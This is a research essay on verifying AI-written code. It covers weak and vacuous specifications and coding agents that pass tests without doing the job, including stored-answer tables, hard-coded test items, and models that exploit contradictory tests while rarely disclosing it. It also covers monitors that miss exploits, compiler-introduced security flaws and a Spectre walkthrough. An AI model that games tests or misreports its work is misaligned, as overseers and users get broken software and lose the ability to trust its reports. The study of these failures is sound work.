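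By the 3/n rule, a thousand passes limit a program's failure rate to about 0.3% on inputs drawn in the same way. This rules out gross errors, but a smaller error could matter a good deal in the authorisation programs. A valid request names one of 4 users, 3 resources, 3 actions, 3 networks and 24 hours, so there are 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 24 = 2,592 valid requests. If a program wrongly grants access on exactly one of them, 1,000 random requests would include that one only about 32% of the time, even if all 1,000 were valid. Testing all 2,592 would certainly find the error and would take less than three times as many runs.

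This isn't possible with the pricing programs, because the specification sets no upper limit on prices or quantities. It also doesn't define what happens when a total is too large for the program's number type, although the prompt included an instruction to preserve "the specified overflow behavior". Di Santi asked for a hand-checked test with a very large quantity, but the published summary of the tests doesn't list one. If the test was left out, the ten programs might give different results for such an order.

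A larger sample would not reveal a mistake in the specification itself. The pricing rules express money in the smallest unit of each currency, such as cents, yen or thousandths of a Bahraini dinar. The first discount begins at 100,000 units, which is $1,000 for an American customer but only 100 dinars, about $265, for a customer in Bahrain. A shop might not want this difference, but a program that follows the rules exactly will pass every test because the expected answers come from the same rules.

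Di Santi also prompted the model to list any assumption it made where the specification was ambiguous. This is an easy way to find gaps, provided that somebody reads the list.

### Are specifications easier to review than code?

Oversight by specification saves effort only if people can judge a specification more easily than the code it replaces. *Djinnlang* (2026), which presents a language in which people write only specifications and models write and prove the code, argues that they can. To specify sorting, a person states that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input, without giving an algorithm. Contradictions also appear early, because no program can satisfy a specification that contradicts itself. Omissions don't show up this way. If the items are customers sorted by age, the two conditions leave open which of two 40-year-olds comes first.

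Critics of the idea often cite the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, he argued that everyday language is easy to use because it makes it easy to say things "the nonsense of which is not obvious". He thought people should be glad of formal notation because its few simple rules exclude a great deal of nonsense. He expected that anyone who tried to instruct machines in plain English would end up having to construct a formal language out of it. His argument opposes specifications in prose and supports formal ones, so it doesn't count against Djinnlang.

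*A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post by the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez on the blog Haskell for all, applies Dijkstra's argument to Symphony, an OpenAI program that manages coding agents. OpenAI published a specification for Symphony and invited people to have an agent build the program from it. Gonzalez points out that the specification contains lists of database fields, formulas and long passages of pseudocode, and is already a sixth as long as OpenAI's own code. Gonzalez had Claude Code build Symphony in Haskell. The result had several bugs, and after Claude fixed them, the program still made no progress on the sample task of creating an empty repository. This was a single attempt in a less common language, and the fault may have been the model's rather than the specification's. A specification a sixth as long as the code would still save a reviewer a lot of time if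 it were complete.

People have always specified programs in natural language, by talking to customers and product managers, as Brooker (2025) points out in response to the worry about ambiguity. But a programmer who found a gap while writing the code could go back and ask. When a model writes the code, people learn of a gap only if the model flags it or a check happens to expose it.

Whether a specification is shorter than the code depends on the software. It is much shorter when a right answer is easier to recognise than to compute, as with sorting. Di Santi's authorisation specification is a table of nine rules, and a program that applies them is little more than the same table with some input handling. The specification of the averaging function, with its limits on the inputs, is longer than the line of C that implements it. Panchekha, who works on formal specifications of web page layout,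 observes that most programs have many specifications, at different levels, rather than a single one for the whole program.

A short specification can also be hard to judge. The one for common elements had two postconditions, and the experts who reviewed it missed its error. Writing specifications is hard too. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) says that writing a precise one often takes more effort than verifying the program. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of 187 contest problems for which it had written a wrong specification. Models are trained on far more Python than Verus, which probably explains part of the difference.

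*FlowCheck* (2026) notes that people who don't program cannot easily inspect formal specifications. It offers them a simpler language for describing what a web application's users can see and do, though this language can express less. Prose is easier to read, but this can mislead reviewers. In a comment on MIRFAC, a 1960s compiler whose input resembled mathematics and plain English, Dijkstra predicted that a reviewer who knew the problem but not programming would be satisfied once they recognised the problem in the text.

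### When a model also writes the specification

*Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) reports that researchers and engineers at two roundtables in 2026 expected models to write more of the specifications, with people judging whether they capture the intent. If people don't do that judging, a verifier's approval may mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues repeated an earlier team's method, in which a model writes a Dafny program for each problem and the verifier checks it. With Claude Opus 4.7, the verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts at a set of simple problems. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny checked that they would finish running, among other things, but had nothing to check their results against. The model was copying the worked example in its instructions, which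 had no postcondition either, so Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting the acceptance rate alone.

Requiring a postcondition helps only if it is strong enough. In their paper's example, a function should return the largest number in a list, but its specification accepts any result of zero or more. The verifier accepts the function even though it returns 0 for [5,3,7]. Their system requires every program to refer to a separate specification, yet 11.5% of its verified programs on one set of problems and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are the most likely cause, though faults in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust could explain some of the failures.

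Models may drift towards specifications that are easy to prove. *TrustedCode* (2026) reports that a model fell back on the simplest specification when the postconditions became complex. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested three models on writing specifications for correct programs. When the models were given only the code, 22.7% of their specifications passed the verifier, compared with 9.3% when they were given the written requirements and the function's inputs and outputs but not the code. Specifications drawn from the code are easier to prove because they mirror it. Mirroring the code would be harmful if the code were wrong. A model that accurately described the faulty averaging function would specify that the sum wraps round to zero, and the verifier would accept that specification.

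One safeguard is to have two models read the requirements separately. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tried this with the entry criteria of clinical trials. One model wrote a specification of which patients qualify, and another wrote a program to identify them. When both received the same list of facts extracted from the text, the program passed the verifier in 50 of 52 trials. When each read the text for itself, agreement fell to 59.3%, even when GPT-4.1 mini filled both roles. A newer pair, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini, agreed on 34.4% and gave contradictory limits for the same measurement in 42.7% of the trials.

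The instructions account for some of the disagreement, because Maji told the first model to take the text literally and the second to infer what the doctors meant. The disagreements are still useful because each one marks a passage that a person should look at, which the near-perfect result with shared facts would have hidden. Agreement also needs checking. In one trial, the second model's program called the first model's specification and returned its answer instead of working out who qualified, and the verifier accepted the program.

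## Code that passes its tests without doing the job

In one of Maji's trials, a program passed the verifier by calling the specification and returning its answer. Coding agents can produce programs like this because they write a program, run the tests, read the failures and try again until everything passes. The team then receives whichever version passed.

This selection matters even if the agent doesn't cheat. Suppose there are 50 tests, and each attempt produces a program that fails on a new random 10% of inputs. An attempt passes all the tests with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the agent will need about 194 attempts on average. By the 3/n rule, 50 passes should limit the failure rate to about 6%, but the program that passes still fails on 10% of inputs. The rule doesn't apply here because it holds only if nobody used the tests to choose the program.

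Real agents need far fewer attempts, because they see which tests failed and change the code in response. The change may fix the fault, or it may only make the code return the answers the tests expect. If every test of a function expects the answer "true", the shortest program that passes always returns true. When the expected answers vary, a stored list of them can still be shorter than a program that works them out. Researchers call earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading "reward hacking".

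Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *SpecBench*. They asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write a C compiler. They gave it 46 tests and kept 299 others hidden. One version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another was a 2,900-line table of stored answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The software that chose between versions used only the visible scores, so it kept the table.

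### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM, a software company whose products control who can use an organisation's computer systems, met this problem early. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), by the company's chief technology officer, describes how a team of three set out in July 2025 to build software whose code people must neither write nor review. People supply specifications and describe how customers would use the product, and agents do the rest. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 per engineer per day on models has room for improvement.

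The agents made little progress until the team added tests, and then they began to take shortcuts such as "return true". McCarthy points out that when a test is stored with the code, an agent can rewrite the test to match the code, or write code that passes the test trivially.

The team therefore turned to scenarios, which describe complete tasks that a user might carry out. It often stores them outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them, and has a language model judge the results. Much of StrongDM's software itself contains models, so the same scenario can turn out differently each time. For this reason the team measures success as a proportion, which it calls satisfaction:

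satisfaction = runs that probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs observed.

Many scenarios involve other companies' services. Running thousands of them an hour against the real services would exceed usage limits and might do damage, so the team uses working replicas of Okta (which manages logins), Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. Willison (2026) reports in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that agents built these replicas from the services' public documentation. The goal was full compatibility with the popular client libraries, the ready-made code that other programs use to communicate with each service.

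### What hidden scenarios leave open

Hiding the scenarios from the agent stops the crudest shortcuts. The agent can't rewrite scenarios it can't access, or hard-code the answers to them. Code that just returns true fails any scenario in which a user should be refused.

The protection weakens if the results go back to the agents, and McCarthy describes scenarios as driving the agents until the software converges. Even if no agent reads a scenario, the process still keeps the version that passed, as in the example with 50 tests. Scenarios not used in development would give a fairer measurement.

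The judge can also be wrong. Suppose a share q of runs is truly satisfactory, and the judge accepts all of these and a share f of the bad ones. Measured satisfaction is then q + (1 − q)f. If 90% of runs are satisfactory and the judge accepts half the bad ones, the team measures 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%. Running more scenarios would make this figure more precise but would not remove the five-point overestimate. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the same class of technology writes and judges the code, so the writer and the judge may miss the same mistakes.

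An inaccurate replica can mislead even a perfect judge. Suppose a service's documentation says that deleting an account ends its access, but the real service lets open sessions continue for an hour. A model that relies on the documentation would build a replica that ends sessions at once, and might build the product on the same assumption. Every scenario in which a dismissed employee's account is deleted would then pass, although in real use the employee would keep access for another hour. The judge would see nothing wrong in the replica, so someone would have to compare it with the real service to find the fault.

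McCarthy's account gives no satisfaction scores and no counts of faults that customers found. It shows that a small team can work this way, but not how reliable the resulting software is.

### Anthropic's C compiler

The evidence is better for a C compiler that Anthropic released in February 2026, because the company published the code and outsiders examined it. Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, as well as the database SQLite and the game Doom.

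Each agent repeatedly claimed a task and merged its changes into the shared code. Carlini spent most of the effort on the agents' environment, especially the tests, because Claude would solve the wrong problem unless the tests were nearly perfect. The tests came from established compiler test suites and open-source programs that the compiler had to build. When new features began to break old ones, Carlini added stricter automatic checks on each change.

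Linux was harder because every agent got stuck on the same bug. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the system's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the result failed to run, recompiling some of the remaining files with GCC narrowed down where the fault was. Agents could then work on faults in different files at the same time.

The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most suites, including GCC's "torture" suite, a large collection of C programs for testing compilers. But Carlini reports that the code it produces is less efficient than GCC's, even when GCC's optimisations are all turned off. On x86 processors it uses GCC to compile one part of Linux's start-up code, because its own version was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in companies' products, was uneasy about programmers releasing software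 they had never verified themselves.

Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, read the code and, in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), compared it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team and called it a competent textbook implementation. But several design choices suggested that the agents had worked towards passing tests rather than finding general solutions. The optimiser, for instance, reads back the compiler's own assembly text instead of using the structured form that compilers normally keep for this purpose. Lattner also found that the compiler apparently doesn't read system headers, the files that describe what an operating system offers to programs. Instead, the compiler's own code contains the items that its tests need. The tests could not reveal this because they needed only those items.

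In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura, the creator of the proof assistant Lean, makes the stronger charge that the compiler hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite and "will not generalize". The essay gives no example, though the header items fit the description.

Testers checked the prediction by compiling random C programs with Claude's compiler. They generated the programs with Csmith and YARPGen, which were written by the research group that Regehr (2026) leads. With Csmith, testers compile each program in two ways and compare the results, while YARPGen calculates what each program should print. In an early trial by other testers, Claude's compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen, without giving any warning. One of the bugs Regehr later found was in how the compiler negated unsigned numbers. In 32 bits, −8 should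 wrap round to 4,294,967,288, but the compiler could treat it as a negative number. Regehr thought most of the bugs were the kind someone might make by writing a C compiler without reading the language standard closely.

Regehr had Codex fix the bugs as YARPGen exposed them. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new programs from each tool revealed no more. By the 3/n rule, the mistranslation rate is at most about 0.0015% on the kind of programs each tool generates. De Moura's prediction was therefore too strong, at least for that part of C, since a compiler that only handled its own tests would have needed far more than 11 fixes. Regehr expected there to be other bugs that the tools could not find. *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (2026) reports 34 serious mistranslation bugs that the original tests had missed.

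Zhao and colleagues found a different omission when they ran the compiler on their own tests. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, and nearly all the gap came from invalid programs that a C compiler should reject. The compiler accepted a call with three arguments to a function that takes two, and two variables with the same name in one block. The torture suite checks only that correct programs work, so it gave the agents no reason to make the compiler reject incorrect ones.

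The hard-coded header items were easiest to find by reading, whereas random programs were better at exposing wrong arithmetic. Regehr argues that the arithmetic bugs would not have survived if Csmith and YARPGen had been among the original tests. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*. Their agents wrote another C compiler in Rust, for about $44 in model fees, with Csmith as one of the checks. The compiler passed 61 of 100 random programs at first and 93 after repairs. The other seven took too long to finish even when compiled with Clang, an established compiler. The 100 programs were the same each time, so the scores show that the repairs lasted but don't measure how the compiler would handle new programs.

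### How often models exploit tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this behaviour by changing tests so that they contradicted the written specification. A program could then pass only by violating the specification, even though the instructions gave it priority over the tests. When one expected result was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks drawn from real projects with many files, but only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems.

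Newer models differ widely in how often they exploit tests. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. In one task, a function had to recognise palindromes while ignoring punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". GPT-5.6 Sol exploited the tests in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69%, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none.

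The three models that exploited the tests mentioned the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of attempts but clearly disclosed it in only 27%, so a team that reads only the final report would often miss it. Telling the models that a human auditor would review every change made no reliable difference.

These rates partly reflect confusing instructions. Ozer and Nti told the models to follow the specification, but also told them that the task is accepted when all tests pass. When they added that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, none of seven models exploited the tests in 280 attempts. *EvilGenie* (2025) also found much less of this behaviour when the task was clear. Three commercial coding agents wrote the expected answers into their programs in 0% to 2.1% of 145 clear problems. On nine ambiguous problems, whose tests ruled out some reasonable solutions, one agent did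 so twice, another three times and the third four times.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, isolated the effect of telling agents what counts as success. Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna were instructed not to exploit a faulty test, but they did so in 30 of 68 cases when they were also told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when they were not told this.

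| Change | Model | Rate before | Rate after | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Stricter instructions, large projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Option to stop and ask for a person, large projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Option to stop and ask for a person, large projects | o3 | 49% | 12% | Zhong and colleagues |
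| No statement that passing code is accepted | GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 6% | Vaid |

The option to stop helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful exploitation fell close to zero, but the models also solved fewer genuine tasks. Letting the models read the tests but not edit them restored their performance on genuine tasks, though they could still write code that treated the test inputs as special cases.

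Wrong tests also occur outside the laboratory. Lahiri's tool exposed one that gave the cube of 5 as 25. An agent trying only to pass that test would make the function return 25 for 5 and the correct cube for every other input.

### Catching exploits and containing them

A second model can check an agent's work for exploits. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86% to 89% of exploits on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on large projects. Vaid's reviewer did better on small programming problems, approving 1 of 172 exploits.

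Rejecting an exploit doesn't stop other agents from learning it. In the same experiment, 59 of 172 agents that could see the rejected code exploited the faulty test anyway. When agents saw a teammate's exploit marked as accepted, 94% did the same, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Keeping rejected code out of the shared record might limit this spread. With one planted cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents exploited the test without a warning, 12 did so after one honest warning in the team chat, and 2 did so after two warnings.

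Claude Opus 5.5 again did not exploit the test. In all 84 cases where it saw an accepted exploit, it reported the test as faulty. But the ranking of models may depend on the setting. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied exploits from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### When the tests are correct

Most of the failures Zhao and colleagues saw were less deliberate than the table of stored answers. Across 30 tasks, from a small data-format reader to an operating system kernel, agents passed nearly all the visible tests, which checked one feature at a time. The hidden tests combined the same features. In a database task, agents often wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping results and filtering them. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. When a query joined two tables and then grouped the results, the grouping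 code couldn't find the columns the join had added.

The worst gaps between scores on visible and hidden tests were larger on larger tasks. The 90th percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of a reference program, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking. That seems too broad, because a test that combines features is also harder to pass. When they added combined tests to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on one database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler. Adding tests evidently helps when the agent lacks information, but not when the task is too difficult for it.

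Regehr suggests pairing checks so that an easy way to pass one fails the other. A compiler uses rules to deduce facts about the values in a program, for example that a number is always even. It is easy to write a rule that is never wrong if it deduces nothing, or one that deduces a great deal if it is allowed to be wrong. Regehr gave Codex one tool that verified that its rules were never wrong and another that measured how much they deduced. The results were better than anything he had seen in a real compiler, though rather long, because neither tool measured length.

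## Security, timing and hardware effects that functional checks miss

Functional tests only compare a program's outputs with the right answers, so, like Regehr's two tools, they miss whatever they don't measure. A program can give the right answer every time and still take longer for some secret keys than for others, leave a password in memory, use up a server's capacity on one awkward request, or change the processor's state in a way that another program can detect.

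Descriptions of software leave these effects out on purpose. They are abstractions, simplified accounts that are useful because they omit detail. The C language, for example, defines what a function returns but not how long it takes. The programmer Joel Spolsky argued in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002) that all but the most trivial abstractions are "leaky", meaning that the details they hide sometimes show through. In one of his examples, a database query runs thousands of times slower than another query for the same data. Such a difference is usually just a nuisance, but if the time depends on a secret, anyone who can measure it learns something about the secret. Security researchers call this a side channel, a route by which information leaks through timing, memory use or other physical effects rather than through outputs.

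### A null check that the compiler removed

A compiler can remove a protection that a programmer wrote without breaking any rule of the language. A well-known case comes from Linux. In C, a pointer holds the address of some data, and a null pointer, normally address zero, means that there is no data. In 2009 the kernel, the core of the operating system, contained these two steps:

```
sk = tun->sk;
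if (!tun) return POLLERR;
```

The first line reads a value from the data that the pointer `tun` points to. The second returns an error if `tun` is null. They are in the wrong order, because the program uses the pointer before checking it.

Reading through a null pointer is undefined behaviour in C, which means that the language standard places no limits on what the program does next. Compilers use this freedom to produce faster code. According to the secure-coding rules of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), GCC could assume that `tun` was not null because the first line reads through it. On that assumption the check could never succeed, so GCC could leave it out.

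The missing check would normally matter little, because reading through a null pointer crashes the program at the first line. But an attacker with an account on the machine could place their own data at address zero. The first line then succeeded, and without the check to make it return an error, the kernel used the attacker's data. GCVE's *CVE-2009-1897* (2009), a public record of the flaw, lists kernel versions 2.6.30 and 2.6.30.1 as affected. Local users could gain privileges if the kernel had been built without a GCC option that keeps such checks.

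Zdrnja (2009), in *A new fascinating Linux kernel vulnerability*, thought almost anyone auditing the source code would miss the flaw. Some readers replied that it was an ordinary coding mistake. A careful reviewer could notice the order of the lines, but would probably expect a crash rather than a takeover of the machine. Brad Spengler, who wrote the attack, said developers had already fixed the bug without understanding what it meant for security.

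Checks for overflow can disappear in the same way. The averaging program's unsigned numbers wrap round when they overflow, but overflow in signed numbers is undefined, so the compiler may assume it never happens. *Silent Bugs Matter*, by Xu, Lu and colleagues, gives the example of a programmer who tests for overflow by checking whether x + 10 is less than x. Without overflow this is never true, so the compiler may delete the test.

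### A password left in memory

*The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) describes a function that reads a password, computes a hash of it (a scrambled form that is hard to reverse), overwrites the password with zeros and returns the hash. The function overwrites the password so that it will no longer be in memory if a fault elsewhere in the program lets an attacker read that memory, or if someone obtains a copy of the memory.

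The program never reads those zeros, so the assignment that writes them is a dead store, which compilers remove to save time. GCC does this by default when optimisation is on. Researchers have proved that the removal is correct by the rules of C. The compiled function still returns the right hash for every password, so no test of its output will show that the password is still in memory.

Programmers can tell the compiler to keep the erasure, but this takes some vigilance. Xu and colleagues found that developers had replaced an ordinary erasure in the Linux kernel's random-number code with `memzero_explicit`, a function the compiler was not supposed to remove. Kernel developers later had to patch that function twice, once because of a GCC optimisation and once because of Clang, LLVM's C compiler.

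Other optimisations can keep a secret in memory longer without deleting any code. A compiler may copy a function's code into its caller to avoid the overhead of a function call. The memory holding the password then stays allocated until the caller returns, which could be much later than the programmer intended.

### Constant-time code that stops being constant-time

Suppose an encryption routine does an extra multiplication whenever a bit of the key is 1. An attacker who can time the routine precisely may be able to work out the key. Authors of cryptographic software therefore write constant-time code, in which no branch and no memory address depends on a secret. (A branch is a point where the program chooses which instructions to run next.)

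A common building block returns x if a secret bit is 1 and y if it is 0. The obvious version uses an "if", which is a branch. The constant-time version first makes a mask, a number whose binary digits are all 1 if the secret bit is 1 and all 0 otherwise, and then calculates

(x AND mask) OR (y AND NOT mask).

When the mask is all ones, the first bracket gives x and the second gives zero. When the mask is all zeros, the first gives zero and the second gives y. The processor does the same operations in both cases.

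A compiler may turn a mask calculation back into a choice that depends on the secret. Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, found this in HACL*, a cryptographic library whose source code had been formally verified to be free of such leaks. One LLVM optimisation, which replaces arithmetic with simpler equivalents, turned the mask calculation into a single "select" operation. A later stage of the compiler translated that operation into each processor's instructions. For RISC-V and 32-bit x86, some versions of LLVM produced a branch on the secret. For 32-bit ARM, they produced code that used the secret to choose which address to read.

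To find out how common this is, Schneider and colleagues compiled eight widely used cryptographic libraries for six kinds of processor with many versions of GCC and LLVM. They ran each routine eight times in an emulator, a program that imitates a processor, changing only the secret. Any difference in the instructions executed or the addresses used therefore had to come from the secret. Running the bit function twice with different keys uses the same idea, but compares outputs instead of the processor's steps.

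Of the 5,716 compiled programs examined, 429 (7.5%) had at least one secret-dependent branch that the compiler had introduced, and 368 (6.4%) had at least one secret-dependent memory access. Newer compilers tended to cause more of these problems. Turning off optimisation reduced them but did not eliminate them. The figures don't measure how many of the leaks an attacker could exploit, and eight runs can miss a leak that occurs only for unusual keys.

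Some code remained constant-time with every compiler in the study, possibly by luck. One widely copied routine used the same kind of mask, and no compiler introduced a leak. When the researchers made harmless-looking changes, such as moving the mask calculation into its own function, compilers began to introduce leaks.

Even checking the intermediate code that a compiler produces before the machine code may not be enough. *Binsec/Rel* (2022), a tool that analyses machine code, examined a function that sorts two secret numbers. Both the source and LLVM's intermediate code were constant-time, but the machine code contained two jumps that depended on the secret. For a newer processor with an instruction that can make the choice without a jump, the compiler used that instruction to choose a memory address, so the program leaked the secret through which address it accessed.

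### How a correct compiler can lose security

D'Silva and colleagues call this problem the correctness-security gap and explain it in terms of what an observer can see. For example, suppose one program sets x to 5 and y to x + 1, while another sets x to 3 and y to x + 3. Both end with y equal to 6, so an observer can tell them apart only by reading x.

Let obs(P) be the set of observations that a program P can produce, and let C(P) be its compiled form. Proofs of compiler correctness establish, roughly, that

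obs(P) = obs(C(P)),

where obs records what the language standard describes, such as outputs. An attacker may observe more, including timing and leftover memory. If obs′ records these as well, the two programs can have equal obs and different obs′. (Earlier sections explained a related reason why secrecy can be lost, which is that a refinement may remove permitted runs.) D'Silva and colleagues therefore propose doing the proofs with a more detailed model of the machine, one that includes what happens to old data in memory and how long operations take.

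Such proofs can be much harder. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) studied the removal of dead stores. Checking that a given removal is correct takes time polynomial in the program's size. Deciding whether it has introduced a new leak is PSPACE-hard for programs with a finite number of states, so no efficient method is likely to exist, and no method can decide it for all programs. They therefore use an efficient algorithm that allows only removals it can show to be secure, which leaves in place some dead stores that could be removed safely.

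Xu and colleagues looked for cases in which a compiler followed the rules of the language but still introduced a security problem. They found 122 such cases after about 1,500 hours of work on 4,827 candidate reports and Linux patches.

| What the compiler did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Removed code that provided security | 60 |
| Added insecure instructions | 25 |
| Left sensitive data outside its intended bounds | 21 |
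| Reordered steps whose order mattered for security | 10 |
| Broke a guarantee about timing | 5 |
| Caused an insecure side effect inside the processor | 1 |

The low count for timing probably reflects what people notice and report. Almost half of the 122 cases could crash the program, which users notice, but a program with a timing leak still works normally. When Schneider and colleagues searched specifically for timing leaks, they found them in hundreds of compiled programs.

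A newer, larger collection uses a broader definition than Xu and colleagues did, including cases where the compiler itself was faulty. In *CISB-Bench*, Pradhan, Saini and colleagues (2026) examined 429 small C programs from GCC and LLVM bug reports and classed 280 as showing a security bug that the compiler had introduced. In 28 of the 280, the main problem was the loss of a run-time protection. Neither collection shows how often such bugs occur in ordinary programs, because both started from reports chosen for looking relevant.

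### What the processor leaves behind

Even if the machine code contains every check the programmer wrote, the processor may briefly run the code that follows a check as if the check had passed when it hadn't. When a branch depends on data that is slow to arrive from memory, a modern processor predicts which way the branch will go, continues, and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. Spectre, an attack disclosed in January 2018, uses this discarded work to read secrets.

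Suppose a program checks that a number i is within the bounds of a list A. If it is, the program reads A[i] and uses the value to choose a location in a second list B, such as B[A[i] × 4096]. The attack goes as follows.

1. The attacker calls the program repeatedly with valid values of i, so that the processor comes to predict that the check will pass.
2. The attacker then supplies a value of i beyond the end of A, chosen so that A[i] refers to a secret byte, s.
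3. While the length of A is still on its way from memory, the processor guesses that the check will pass. It reads s, then reads B[s × 4096].
4. The length arrives and the check fails, so the processor discards both results.
5. The location it read in B is still in the cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 possible locations, and the fast one reveals s.

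The program never returns the secret, and if a test supplies an invalid i, the check rejects it. The processor also follows its instruction set, which defines how each instruction changes the registers and memory but doesn't require abandoned work to leave the cache unchanged.

Constant-time code can also be vulnerable to speculative execution. *VellSSLH* (2026) notes that when a processor mispredicts a branch, it can bypass a bounds check and reach secret data that the program would never access in normal execution. LLVM offers a defence called speculative load hardening, which tracks whether the processor has mispredicted and makes later operations depend on that record, so that discarded speculative work cannot leak the data it read.

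### Rounding differences and a compiler fault in Claude's servers

Effects below the level of the specification can also damage a program's outputs, and the checks may be too coarse to detect the damage. In August and September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, records that the company had identified the causes by 12 September and published a technical postmortem on 17 September.

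InfoQ (2025) summarises the three overlapping faults in the postmortem. One sent requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour, on 31 August, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another was a configuration mistake that corrupted output on servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips. The third was in XLA, the compiler for those chips, and affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

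The compiler fault arose in the step that picks the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model assigns every possible token a probability, and the server picks from the most probable ones. According to Anthropic's postmortem, the model calculated these probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler could switch some operations to 32 bits because the chip ran those more efficiently.

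For example, numbers between 0.25 and 0.5 are about 0.002 apart in that 16-bit format, so token probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.4005 both round to about 0.4004. A 16-bit operation therefore treats the two tokens as tied, while a 32-bit operation ranks the second higher. According to the postmortem, operations that should have agreed on the most probable token sometimes disagreed, and the server could then drop that token.

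Engineers had added a workaround for this problem in December 2024. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to handle the difference in precision and removed the workaround, which exposed a separate bug. A fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model settings and numbers of requests processed together. Unlike the deletion of the null check, this was an ordinary compiler fault, because no rule permitted the wrong results.

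Anthropic said its evaluations had not captured the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If an evaluation scores only the final answer, a run in which the model picks a wrong word and then corrects itself still gets full marks. Inspecting the model's weights would not have revealed the fault either, because it was in the software that ran the model.

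### How often working AI-written code is insecure

AI-written programs pass through the same compilers and processors as other programs, and the models also introduce security flaws of their own. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured these flaws with SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks from real Python projects. In each task, a coding agent had to add a feature that a human programmer had once written insecurely and that the project had later fixed. The request described what the feature should do but did not mention the security problem. Each task had human-written tests, on average 67 for function and 3.5 for security.

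The team combined four models with three agent frameworks, which are programs that let a model read files, edit code and run commands. Below, "works" means that a solution passed the functional tests, and "secure" means that it passed both sets of tests. All figures are percentages of the 186 tasks.

| Model | Works: SWE-agent | Works: OpenHands | Works: Claude Code | Secure: SWE-agent | Secure: OpenHands | Secure: Claude Code |
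|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0 | 53.2 | 41.4 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1 | 50.5 | 34.9 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 21.5 | 36.0 | 40.3 | 5.4 | 9.1 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3 | 19.9 | 12.9 | 6.5 | 8.1 | 3.8 |

Averaged over the twelve combinations, 35% of solutions passed the functional tests, but only 8% were also secure. If a team had relied on those tests alone, about three quarters of the solutions it accepted would have been insecure.

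Ordinary code should do better than this, because every task came from a place where a person had already made a security mistake. The results also cannot show whether models are worse than people, because the team chose tasks whose original human versions would all have failed the security tests. But a few security tests per task can only detect particular weaknesses, so some solutions in the "secure" columns may have others.

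One failure was a timing leak. The task, from the web framework Django, was to write a function that checks a password against the stored hash. Some accounts have no usable password, and the secure version does a dummy calculation for them so that the reply takes about as long as usual. Claude 4 Sonnet's version returned at once. It correctly refused the login, but an attacker could infer from the fast reply that the username existed.

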